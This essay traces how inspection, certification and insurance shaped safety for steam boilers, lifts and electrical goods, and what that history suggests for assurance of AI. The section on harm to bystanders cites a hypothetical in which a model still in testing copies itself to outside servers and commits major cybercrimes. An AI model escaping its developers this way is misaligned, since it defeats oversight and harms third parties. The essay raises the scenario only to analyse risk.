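# Reliability assurance in markets for risky technologies, and its implications for AI

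## What is reliability assurance, and why do buyers need it?

Reliability assurance is evidence, from someone other than the seller, that a product will work as promised without causing harm. Inspectors, testing laboratories, certifiers and insurers have supplied it for steam boilers, electrical goods, aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose dangers most buyers could not judge for themselves. Firms now sell similar certificates and insurance policies to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems or want to use them. Some insurers, certification firms and safety researchers expect customers' demand for trustworthy AI to fund protection against its most serious dangers. Scholars who have studied insurance, auditing and liability in other industries suspect that this demand will mostly fund efforts to reduce everyday failures.

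A Lancashire mill owner buying a steam boiler in the 1860s could see the shell, the fittings and whether the boiler was new, but not whether the long iron flue that ran through the water would withstand the pressure around it. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) describes a boiler at Burton-on-Trent that was new, well made and well mounted, but exploded in 1865 because its flue had no strengthening rings. Such boilers were common in some districts, and at some works they burst one after another while people there still thought the rings unnecessary.

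The danger became harder to see once the boiler was in use. Builders set boilers in brickwork and covered the tops to keep in the heat, and leaks then ate away the iron underneath. Marten, chief engineer to a company that sold boiler inspection and insurance, knew of one set whose tops had grown dangerously thin after about seven years beneath brick arches, and of another, under a layer of ashes, that reached the same state in less than two. He listed 1,046 explosions on land, rail and water, which killed 4,076 people. He attributed 145 of the explosions to worn or corroded boilers and 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, and could not classify 397. His job gave him a motive to dwell on faults that only an inspector would find, but he did show his fellow engineers pieces of corroded plate.

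Contemporaries disagreed about who was responsible for the danger. *Pratt's Steam Boiler Explosion*, in Scientific American, blamed the user, Pratt, because he had bought his boiler cheap and had taken on all responsibility "for the safety or danger of those around it". It also called for boiler inspectors in every city.

### Who checks, who pays, and who loses

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines the usual terms for checks of this kind, including testing, inspection, audit and certification. Warranties and insurance belong with them because they serve some of the same purposes for buyers in other ways. These forms of assurance differ most in who receives the money.

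| Form | Who checks, and what | Who usually pays the checker | Who loses money if the check is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory measures particular characteristics of a sample by a set procedure | The manufacturer, sometimes because a customer insists | The buyer; the laboratory risks its good name |
| Inspection | An inspector examines a particular item or installation, often relying on professional judgement | The owner, the buyer or an insurer | The owner, unless the inspector has accepted liability |
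| Audit | An auditor gathers records and other evidence to see how far an organisation, process or product meets stated requirements | The organisation under audit | Whoever relied on the audit; the auditor risks its good name and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Certification | An outside body states formally that a product or firm meets a written standard | The seller | The buyer; the certifier risks its good name and future fees |
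| Warranty | The seller, if anyone | Nobody separately; the cost is in the price | The seller, within the terms of the promise |
| Insurance | The insurer, or an inspector on its behalf, if it chooses to look | The policyholder, through the premium | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |

A warranty is a promise by the seller, so strictly it falls outside reliability assurance. A generous warranty is still evidence of quality, since a maker of bad boilers could not afford to offer one. Insurance is evidence only when the insurer inspects the product before agreeing to cover it. This is called insurance-linked inspection, and it means that the inspector or the inspector's employer must pay if the product fails.

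Certifiers are in a weaker position. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. The firm being checked also often pays for the check. The US National Academies describe independent testing as a service to the manufacturer, which a buyer or a regulator may require. The checker therefore has a client who would like to pass, though this need not corrupt anyone.

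Buyers can also misread an accurate certificate. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give the example of a coffee pot whose standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, so a pot that passes may still start a fire. They also point out that an inspection generally applies only to the items inspected, or to the batch the sample came from.

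From here on, "third party" has its meaning from the law and economics of accidents: a bystander harmed by a product they neither sold, bought nor used. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the same term means an independent checker.

### The market for lemons

Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones still have to decide what to pay. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out the consequences using second-hand cars ("lemons" is American slang for bad ones). The same reasoning applies to second-hand boilers.

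Suppose three owners each have a boiler to sell. The sound one is worth £200 to its owner, the middling one £120 and the bad one £20. Mill owners value each boiler at 50% more than its owner does, or £300, £180 and £30, so all three sales would benefit both sides. But the buyers cannot tell which boiler is which, so they will offer no more than the average value to them, £170. The owner of the sound boiler would rather keep it than take £170, and withdraws. Buyers realise this and cut their offer to £105, the average of £180 and £30. That is less than £120, so the owner of the middling boiler withdraws too. Only the bad boiler sells, for at most £30. The buyers and sellers miss out on two sales that would have made them £160 better off in total.

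In Akerlof's model, no cars are sold. Their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p*, owners offer only the cars they value at less than *p*. The average quality on sale is then *p*/2, which is worth only 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

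Now suppose an inspector can grade boilers correctly and charges £20. The owner of the sound boiler can sell it with a certificate for up to £300, or £280 after the fee, and does so. Buyers will then assume that a boiler without a certificate is middling at best. That gives the middling boiler's owner a reason to have it graded too, since selling it for £180 leaves £160 after the fee, and it is worth only £120 to keep. The bad boiler sells without a certificate, at the price of a bad boiler. Lecture notes from MIT describe the lemons principle and the "full disclosure principle" as roughly inverses, which fits the example, because once proof of quality is available and cheap, buyers can infer that a seller who offers none has a bad product.

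Certification works only if buyers believe the inspector. A false certificate could raise the price of the bad boiler by as much as £270, so its owner would pay far more than £20 for one. But certification can revive the trade even if some certificates are false. Buyers who know that some certified boilers are bad will pay a little less for all of them, but the owner of the sound boiler still does better by selling as long as fewer than about three in ten certificates are false.

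Sellers can also reassure buyers without certificates. Akerlof listed guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere next time. Brands probably work best for products that people buy often and that fail often enough for a reputation to form. Some boilers ran for thirty or even fifty years, so a mill owner would have had few chances to retaliate.

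The lemons argument also requires a seller who knows more than the buyer. Akerlof showed that when both have the same estimate of quality, trade continues at a price that reflects it. The Burton-on-Trent boiler, which was sold and then exploded, may have been an example. If its maker also thought the rings unnecessary, nobody was hiding anything. In such cases, an inspector has to discover something that neither the buyer nor the seller knew, which is harder than vouching for an honest seller. The need for an inspector is also harder to see from the market, because buyers don't stay away when both sides are ignorant of the problem.

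### Three ways for assurance to go wrong

Adverse selection is the lemons problem for insurers and certifiers. When they cannot tell good risks from bad, the worst risks are the most eager to buy. Akerlof's example was medical insurance for older people. As the premium rises, healthy people drop out, those who remain cost more to cover, and the premium has to rise again. He cited a 1956 American survey in which hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 per cent of those over 65. This fits the theory, though lower incomes in old age might explain some of the gap. Similarly, an insurer that charged every boiler owner the same premium without inspecting the boilers could expect to attract owners whose boilers were in poor condition.

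Insurance can make firms less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. A Manchester association that inspected boilers refused for some years to insure them, on the ground that insurance would "induce a carelessness" (quoted in Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*). Insurers can counter this by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, charging careless firms more, or refusing cover to firms that ignore their safety rules. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover creates. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but sceptics of insurance could accept this condition too, since it allows that insurance may fail to reduce harm.

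A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might award. A company with £10 million would lose £10 million in a disaster whether the victims lost £20 million or £2 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. It also has little reason to buy insurance against those further losses. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect. Large companies are affected too, but only in very large accidents.

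### Harm to buyers and harm to bystanders

In 1870 a witness told a parliamentary committee about a boiler at a bobbin factory next door to a school. As Bartrip quotes the evidence, the boiler burst while the children were in the playground, brought down the factory, buried 25 of them and killed eight. The children had no part in the purchase of the boiler. In the example above, the £300 that a mill owner would pay for a sound boiler includes the value of not having his own mill wrecked. It includes nothing for the neighbours, unless conscience or the law makes him count them. (Mill hands are a borderline case. They had not chosen the boiler, but they worked by its steam.)

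Trout sorts accidents by whether they mainly harm customers or third parties, and by size, with $100 million as the threshold for a large one. In a small AI accident, a customer might suffer a minor loss after taking faulty advice from a chatbot, or a model might reproduce a third party's copyrighted work. For a large accident that mainly harms customers, Trout imagines an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out actions with little or no human supervision) that writes a bug into a firm's core software and causes widespread shutdowns. In the example of a large accident that harms third parties, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

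That last example is a severe risk, meaning a low-probability event whose damage falls largely on third parties and may exceed what the responsible firm could pay. The term also covers AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks, which Trout's scheme excludes because it deals only with accidents. Everyday failures are small and frequent, and they matter to assurance differently because customers notice them, complain and can take their business elsewhere.

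### Three tests, and why they come apart

The same three questions apply to assurance for boilers, aircraft or AI. Did it raise adoption, so that people who would otherwise have held back bought or used the technology? Did it reduce harm? Did it protect third parties?

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing another. The leaky certificate raises adoption even though more than a quarter of the boilers it covers are bad, and the coffee-pot standard may reassure buyers about a hazard that nobody has examined. Success at the first test can even undo success at the second. If inspection halves the danger of each boiler but the number of boilers triples, total yearly harm rises by half, so a fair account needs the harm per boiler as well as the total. Conversely, a compulsory check might save many lives without increasing boiler sales, because buyers had never worried about the danger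 or because the check made boilers more expensive.

The third test is the easiest to fail without anyone in the trade noticing. Buyers pay for evidence about losses they would bear themselves, and sellers pay for whatever evidence buyers ask for. Some precautions protect everybody. For example, preventing a boiler from bursting protects both the mill that bought it and the school next door. Other precautions, such as moving the boiler away from the wall shared with the school, cost the buyer money and do little to protect him. How much the precautions that protect buyers also protect others depends on the engineering, and varies from one technology to the next.

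British mill owners took up high-pressure boilers, which ran economically, without any outside check. Bartrip puts the number of these boilers in the thousands by the 1840s, and the first general inspection scheme for boilers on land dates from 1855. Steam power continued to spread after inspection began. Inspection may have hastened that later spread, but the sequence of events cannot show that it did.

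Recorded explosions kept rising after 1855, but this is weak evidence against the inspectors because more boilers were in use by then and record-keeping had improved. Bartrip thinks the figures for the first half of the century are almost certainly far too low. A low accident rate among inspected boilers would also be weaker evidence for inspection than it seems, because owners who volunteer for it may already be more careful. Better evidence would come from comparing similar towns or trades of which only some had inspection, or from a rule that required inspection for careful and careless owners alike.

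## What did inspection and insurance do for steam boilers?

Nineteenth-century Britain and France come close to offering such a comparison. From 1823 France set legal standards for steam boilers and sent state engineers to check them. Britain regulated the boilers on passenger ships and trains but let factory owners decide whether to call in an inspector, and at first most did not.

### Inspection, then insurance

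In Britain, recorded explosions roughly doubled or more in each decade from the 1830s to the 1860s. Bartrip takes these figures from a parliamentary committee of 1870:

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 21 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 118 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 588 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 926 |

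Better records and the growing number of boilers account for part of the rise in deaths. But from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines, so the spread of steam power is unlikely to explain all of it.

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, proposed that steam users should employ their own inspectors. In January 1855 he founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, after sending out 635 invitations and enrolling 271 members. They paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

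The association inspected boilers and gave advice, but at first it paid nothing if one burst, because it feared that insurance would make owners careless. It had fewer than 2,000 boilers under its control in the 1860s, according to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. In 1859 its former chief engineer helped set up a company that both inspected and insured boilers, and by 1865 that company covered more than 10,000. In 1864 the association relented and offered a guarantee on the boilers it inspected, which was effectively insurance. Five more insurers opened between 1862 and 1882. By the 1880s, insurers covered about half of Britain's roughly 100,000 boilers.

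The lack of insurance had put some owners off the association, so they may have wanted an inspector with money at stake. But the insurer was also cheaper, charging 20 shillings a year per boiler, while the association charged 30 plus a joining fee. Bartrip reports that steam users often insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get cheap inspection.

### What the inspectors did

Seventeen of the insurer's 20 shillings paid for inspection and only 3 for insurance. Inspectors made five visits a year and went inside the boiler on one of them. They recorded how far corrosion had advanced and recommended repairs. The insurers thought boilers burst mainly because they wore out, so they based premiums on a boiler's size and especially its age.

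This work was expensive, but the quicker hydraulic test could miss the wear. In that test, an inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure above its working level. Marten, the insurer's engineer who collected records of explosions, knew of dangerously corroded old boilers that had withstood double their working pressure. He counted 219 explosions in Britain in the four years to 1870, and believed that regular examination would have revealed nearly all of the faults that caused them.

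French engineers relied more on strong construction. A rule of 1828 required thicker plates for wider boilers and higher pressures. It set the minimum thickness at 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3, where *d* was the boiler's diameter and *n* its working pressure in atmospheres. The French safety factor was ten, twice what the Manchester association recommended, so that a boiler would still be strong enough after years of wear. State engineers inspected the outside of each boiler once a year and mainly checked that the compulsory safety devices were in place. Fressoz considers their monitoring inferior to that of the British insurers, who had more resources.

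But British inspectors could not make anyone follow their advice. The chairman of one insurer, National Boiler, told the 1870 committee that his company could only refuse to renew a policy. He knew of boilers that had stayed in use after the company stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous results. The company's chief engineer, Henry Hiller, said that most clients were reluctant to stop production for an internal examination. If a client would not stop, the company had to drop the client or examine only the outside of the boiler.

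### How much safer were insured boilers?

Fressoz estimates that about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both countries in the 1860s. The rate was about 2 in 10,000 among British boilers that insurers inspected, which implies that it was above 6 in 10,000 among those they did not.

The calculation needs the share of British boilers under inspection, and nobody took a census. The largest insurer had just over 10,000 in 1865, and Hiller put the total under any independent inspection in 1870 at fewer than 20,000. Insurers estimated that Britain had 80,000 to 90,000 boilers in the 1860s. Suppose, then, that the inspected share was 15%, and let *u* be the yearly number of explosions per 10,000 uninspected boilers:

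0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × *u* = 6

This makes *u* about 6.7. A share of 10% would give 6.4 and 20% would give 7.0, so the answer doesn't depend much on the guess. The estimate assumes that the records were equally complete for both groups. If small explosions at uninsured works often went unreported, the true rate there was higher.

On these figures, an uninspected boiler was more than three times as likely to explode as an inspected one. Some of that gap probably existed before inspection. A witness told the 1870 committee that the firms paying for inspection were those that already kept their boilers in good order. Insurers could also turn bad boilers away. But if an owner repaired a boiler to get cover, the insurer had prompted the improvement, so some of the gap due to selection should still be credited to inspection.

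The national rate offers a way to check. If insurers had merely picked out the safe boilers, signing up more of them would have left the national rate at about 6. If inspection accounted for the whole gap, then raising the inspected share from 15% to 50% would have brought the national rate down to about 4.4. The figures that Fressoz gives for 1882 to 1892 put it at 4.9:

| Country | Explosions a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths a year per 10,000 boilers |
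|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The French rate fell by about as much, which makes this weaker evidence for inspection. But France was also changing its rules. In 1865 it dropped the rule on thickness and the yearly state visit, and French owners began to form associations on the Manchester model. From 1880 the law required a yearly inspection inside and out, without specifying who should do it. Both countries were therefore moving towards regular examination, and better boilers may have helped too. In Britain, mild steel began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Bartrip lists these improvements alongside private inspection as possible reasons for the fall in deaths, and does not try to separate their effects.

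The British figures are also less exact than they look. Bartrip reprints another series that averages 39 explosions a year from 1882 to 1885. That is 3.3 to 3.9 per 10,000 boilers, depending on whether Britain had 120,000 boilers or 100,000.

Inspection very probably prevented explosions, because inspectors kept finding boilers that were close to failure and some owners repaired or replaced them. The threefold gap is best read as an upper limit on the effect. Simpler claims of success are weaker evidence. Grace's Guide, in *Manchester Steam Users Association*, notes that in 1896 only one of the 44 explosions the association had recorded over the past year was in a member's boiler. But if members still had about 2,000 of Britain's 120,000 boilers, they would have had one explosion or none even with boilers no safer than anyone else's.

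### Did insurers have a reason to inspect?

The Manchester association's chief engineer argued that insurers lacked a strong reason to prevent explosions, because competent inspection cost them more than letting boilers burst and paying compensation. *Steam Boilers* (Inangahua Times, 1880) reported his account of a boiler at Halifax that had been insured since 1871. Nobody had examined the inside for more than four years. The owners had no warning and thought the boiler safe until it burst, killing one of the partners, the manager and four workmen.

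He worked for a competitor, but the prices support his claim. Inspection cost owners 17 shillings a boiler, or £8,500 a year for 10,000 boilers. If it prevented five explosions a year, roughly the whole gap between inspected and uninspected boilers, each prevented explosion would have had to save the insurer £1,700 in claims to match that cost. The insurance part of the fee was 3 shillings a boiler, which brought in only £1,500 a year. With two explosions a year, that could cover claims of at most £750 each, before any other expenses.

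Owners therefore paid for most of the inspection because they wanted it themselves, perhaps to avoid losses that their policies did not cover. An insurer that had already collected the fee could save money by skipping the visit, at least until its customers noticed. The money it could lose in an explosion was a small part of its reason to inspect well, and its reputation with boiler owners probably mattered more.

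### Hartford Steam Boiler and the American record

The first American boiler insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened in Connecticut in 1866. According to the website of the company, now known as HSB, its founders reasoned that insurance would encourage owners to accept inspection and would guarantee that the inspection was good. The company also says that "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers.

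The early inspections found serious faults. *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, in Scientific American, printed the company's report for February 1869, when it had about 2,500 boilers in its care. Its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of which they considered dangerous. They condemned four boilers. In one boiler the plates were so thin that an inspector's hammer went through. The company said there were many similar cases in places where the law already required yearly inspections, because the law required only the hydraulic test.

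Fifty years after Hartford was founded, Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection reduced the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Fitch gave no figures for the ratio but explained how premiums were set. One formula charged $25 for each boiler, to cover inspection and overheads, then $2 for every $1,000 of cover and a further 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler. A single boiler with $5,000 of cover would cost $35.50 a year, before an adjustment for the district. As in Britain, most of the premium paid for things other than claims, and inspection alone took about half.

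Fressoz, by contrast, judges that Hartford failed to attract customers and reduce risk as British insurers had. Between 1882 and 1892, American boilers exploded about four times as often as British ones and killed twelve times as many people for each boiler in use. These figures are hard to reconcile with the company's account as a description of its effect on the United States as a whole. But Hartford could have made its customers' boilers much safer and still had too few customers to change the national rate. Fressoz does not give the rate for insured American boilers, which would show whether this happened.

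Distance may have kept many boiler owners out of insurers' reach. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gave Hartford's count of 170 explosions in 1880, 47 of them in sawmills and other woodworking mills. Fressoz describes American sawmills as scattered through forests, often with poor machinery and little supervision. Fitch says that inspectors travelling in the South and West did less work in the same time than those in the crowded North. A visit to a mill with one small boiler also cost more per boiler than a visit to a large plant. The Manchester association, by contrast, took members only from within 35 miles of the city. Inspection tied to insurance was probably cheapest where boilers stood close together, and hardest to sell to the remote mills that most needed it. Fitch also blamed a national hurry to build and expand, which insurers could do little about.

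Inspection sometimes failed Hartford's customers too. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The boiler had been inspected and insured since 1891. One of Hartford's managers, quoted in JF Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code, dated 1914, for designing, making and inspecting boilers. Forty-nine states eventually adopted parts of it as law. Construction rules can prevent faults that no inspector would find, an idea the French had ninety years earlier.

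### Did assurance sell boilers?

Assurance had little visible effect on whether British firms bought boilers. They had perhaps 80,000 in the 1860s, and even then inspectors saw only about one in six. American factories had thousands before Hartford wrote its first policy. The inspectors and insurers created a market for inspection among people who already used steam. Some of them also wanted to save money, and the Manchester association advised its members on how to burn less coal.

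In France, assurance did more for adoption, by satisfying the neighbours and the government rather than the buyers. In 1823 the Minister of the Interior heard about explosions abroad and banned high-pressure engines near homes, which in effect banned them from cities. Industrialists objected, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for safety standards, which became the compromise that let the engines in. Fressoz tells a similar story about a huge gas tank in central Paris, which was already built and which the government did not want to pay the owner to take down. The new safety rules made the tank safer, but they also made it legal to put others like it in cities across France. Safety standards can therefore make each machine less dangerous while bringing more machines close to people who never wanted them.

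### The people next door

Preventing an explosion protected everyone nearby, regardless of who had paid for the inspection. But British insurers set premiums by the boiler's size and age, so a boiler beside a school would have cost no more to insure than the same boiler in a field. In 1866 a government investigator recommended that owners keep boilers out of the main blocks of their buildings, but doing so would not have lowered their premiums.

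The larger gap was the boilers that nobody inspected. In 1869 three members of parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection under the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce. Bartrip records that directors of the Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Company, the renamed firm founded in 1859, travelled to London that July to lobby against it. Hiller wrote to the Board's president that state inspection would be expensive and inconvenient and would hinder better designs. The bill's sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate, probably because of this pressure.

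The insurers had some grounds for opposing state inspection. French state engineers saw less of a boiler than British insurers did, and badly corroded boilers had passed under American laws that required only a pressure test. But parliament could have made inspection compulsory and left the work to private inspectors under government supervision, as the investigator of 1866 had proposed. The committee of 1870–71, whose chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, rejected every form of compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would stop feeling responsible.

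An 1882 act let the Board of Trade investigate explosions but not inspect boilers. Trade unions backed further bills in the 1880s for compulsory inspection, compulsory insurance or certificates of competence for boiler attendants. All failed, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them. If inspection explained the whole difference in explosion rates between insured and uninsured boilers, extending it to the roughly 50,000 uninsured boilers would have prevented about 29 explosions a year at the rates of 1882 to 1892. The true number is smaller, perhaps much smaller, because of selection. But the success of private inspection had helped to keep it voluntary, and the owners who stayed out were likely to include the most careless.

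For much of the century, the people hurt by those boilers also had little hope of compensation. An injured workman could rarely afford to sue, and would usually lose unless he could show that his employer had been personally negligent. A boiler-maker told the committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Judges and officials long regarded insurance against claims from the public as contrary to public policy. Insurers' interests were closer to the victims' on liability, because owners who were liable for accidents had more reason to buy a policy. Fressoz finds that British insurers pressed legislators to hold owners responsible.

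An inspector could also be liable, at least in the United States. Philadelphia required boiler owners to have a certificate of safe working pressure, and an 1869 Pennsylvania law allowed Hartford to issue these certificates. When a boiler certified by Hartford exploded and killed a child, the parents sued the company. In *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co* (1883), the federal Circuit Court for eastern Pennsylvania accepted that a company with this legal authority owed a duty to people outside the contract. The judge told the jury to find for the parents if a careless inspection had led Hartford to certify too high a pressure.

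The parents lost. Hartford's inspectors testified that the boiler had passed the prescribed test, and the city's own inspector said nobody could have discovered the weakness in the iron beforehand. The parents' experts criticised the boiler's flat cast-iron end, but the judge said Hartford could not be negligent for approving a type in common use, even if safer ones existed. The ruling gave inspectors a reason to follow normal practice carefully, but much less reason to demand anything better. Even if the parents had won, Hartford would have paid little, because the judge had limited damages to the value of the child's services to his parents until he came of age.

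American insurers covered more of the harm that boilers did to other people as the law made owners pay for it. By 1916, Fitch reports, a single boiler policy could cover damage to other people's property as well as deaths and injuries for which the owner was liable. Insurers had considered about $5,000 a boiler the proper average a few years earlier, but cover of several hundred thousand dollars was no longer unusual. Fitch attributed part of the increase to new state laws on liability and workers' compensation. For comparison, the Brockton explosion destroyed property worth about $250,000.

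Combined inspection and insurance also spread to lifts, where the danger was mostly to passengers and owners bought policies to cover their liability. Gray, in *Elevator Insurance*, traces the business to 1888, when a British company began selling American building owners cover of up to $10,000 per policy. In the first ten months of 1889, a New York competitor inspected 2,000 lifts and found that 600 needed repairs or alterations. Insurers later helped write the first American lift code, published in 1921. Their policies promised an inspection every three months, but Gray has found no records showing whether inspectors kept to that schedule.

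## How did insurers' laboratories change electrical goods and cars?

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year New England had had at least 23 electrical fires, according to the handbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) gives a more alarming account, that 23 of 65 insured mills had electrical fires. The 65 were presumably the mills that had already installed electric light, so about a third of those mills had a fire.

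The insurers of those mills were factory mutuals, which belonged to the mill owners they covered. Atkinson (1900), the president of one, recalled in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* that the wires were naked and sometimes strung one directly above another. He also recalled that fires were very frequent in the first year, though none was very costly. The mutuals' engineers soon wrote rules for installing electric light.

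Ordinary fire insurers faced the problem on a larger scale at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where miles of new wiring ran through buildings of plaster and jute. They considered refusing cover, then hired William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to examine the wiring. Merrill had already urged his employers, the Boston insurers, to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had declined. This account comes from Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history that reprints passages from *The Disaster Experts* by the historian Scott Knowles. It is more reliable on dates and procedures than on its claim that the organisation prevented "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths.

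The insurers did cover the fair, at least partly because of Merrill's inspections. In 1894, with money from fire insurers and some equipment makers, Merrill opened a testing bureau above a Chicago fire station, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1895 he and his small staff carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to help fund the bureau.

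### From a wiring code to a label

By 1896 the United States had five mutually incompatible electrical codes, which made it hard to design a product for the whole country. Earley describes the meeting that year where insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies began work on a single code. Some feared that strict rules would make wiring too expensive. The minutes record a complaint that the Board of Trade's conservative rules had made the business stagnate in London.

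Under the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, installers had to treat every wire as if it were bare, however good its insulation. The code set out how much current each thickness of wire could carry and required "approved" coverings and safety devices. Inspectors could waive some of the rules in writing. Most inspectors then worked for insurers, so insurers often decided what counted as approved.

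In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mill owners to require, in every contract for electrical work, that the contractor follow the code and use only fittings from the insurers' approved list. A manufacturer whose switches were not on the list would lose orders from any mill that took the advice. Similar pressure could reach ordinary businesses through their banks. Lenders required fire insurance from firms that borrowed to pay for buildings and stock (Rhodes 2015, *Conflagration in Baltimore*), so an owner who needed a loan had a reason to buy what the insurer approved. It is unclear how often insurers refused cover, or charged more, because of an unapproved fitting.

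Local law could extend the rules to owners who had no insurance, because a town that adopted the code also adopted its requirement for approved equipment. Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, call this code the most widely adopted building code in the world.

UL's label, introduced in about 1906, let buyers see which goods had passed its tests. A manufacturer submitted samples, and UL's engineers tested them for ten days to six months. A council of outside experts, many of them prominent insurers, reviewed the findings. About half the products passed. Inspectors then visited the factory and attached labels only to goods that matched the approved sample.

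The factory visits were needed because a manufacturer could submit a good sample for testing and then sell something cheaper, and competition might force honest rivals to do the same. Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill argued that even the most careful test of one sample could not guarantee the quality of a factory's later output. By then UL did 60% of its work outside its laboratories, and its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories. For some industries it also collected labelled goods after months or years of use and retested them.

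Manufacturers sometimes resisted UL's standards. A UL report in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49* describes a five-year dispute over rubber-covered wire, which ended when the makers agreed to factory inspections and labels.

### Who paid for the laboratory?

Manufacturers increasingly paid for this work. Crawford and Goh write that the National Board supported UL at a large annual cost, and put UL's yearly budget at $300,000 by 1916. But Merrill complained that press notices saying much the same "will not bear analysis" beside UL's published accounts. He said the insurers had contributed a quarter of a million dollars, apparently in total. So manufacturers were probably paying for much of the work well before 1917, when UL separated its finances from the National Board's.

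The National Board and UL both had reasons to separate. A National Board official worried about being drawn into lawsuits over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill wanted UL to be independent of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

A certifier can become lenient when the firms it checks pay it, but UL had some protection against this. It charged the manufacturer whether the product passed or failed, though only a pass led to further fees for factory inspection. Insurers also kept some influence over UL after they stopped funding it. The chairman of its board from 1921 to 1938 was a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, which stood to lose money if goods with UL's label caused fires.

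### What the label counts can show

UL's inspectors used a few thousand labels when the service began, 30 million in 1912 and 40 million in 1913. By 1923 they were using 50 million a month. These figures show that manufacturers wanted the label, but they don't measure what share of electrical goods carried it. They include labels on fire hose, fire doors and other non-electrical goods.

It is harder to tell whether the label helped to sell electricity itself. The Chicago fair had more than 100,000 light bulbs before UL existed, and mills had installed electric light a decade earlier. Even so, insurers could probably delay electrification more than the spread of steam, because so many businesses needed fire insurance to borrow. Their willingness to insure wired buildings helped the electrical industry, and a single national code made it easier to sell the same product everywhere, but nobody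 seems to have measured either effect.

The evidence on fires is also thin. There appears to be no continuous count of American electrical fires from the 1890s onwards, let alone one that separates labelled from unlabelled goods. Atkinson wrote in 1900 that his company had yet to suffer a considerable loss from electricity, although it probably insured more electrical hazard than almost any other insurer in the world. His statement does not show how far the number of fires fell under the mutuals' wiring rules, because the frequent fires of the first year had not caused heavy losses either.

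Brearley (1923) was less confident about the total harm in *A Symbol of Safety*, a promotional book to which UL held the copyright. Brearley conceded that the dangers of electricity had widened with its use and that its yearly toll of life and property was "formidable". As with boilers, total harm could have risen even if each appliance had become safer.

American homes had just over 350,000 fires in 2023, less than half the number in 1980. Crawford and Goh attribute much of this decline to standards that grew out of the early work of UL and the National Board. The figures are consistent with that claim but don't test it, because UL was already 86 years old in 1980, its label had been common for decades, and changes in heating, smoking and smoke alarms could also have reduced fires since then.

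UL very probably prevented some fires. It rejected about half of what manufacturers sent in, and they often changed a failed product and resubmitted it. When UL criticised some of the standard fire sprinklers of the day, their manufacturers began making the improvements indicated in its reports. These are good reasons to think labelled goods were safer, but we can't tell from them how much harm the label prevented.

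### Insurers who could live with fires

The insurers who supported Merrill had done much less about older causes of fire. According to Rhodes, the historian Sara Wermiel found that the industry's failure to distinguish safe buildings from unsafe ones infuriated critics, who believed it made cities more dangerous. Owners had less reason to pay extra for a fire-resistant building if it didn't lower their premiums.

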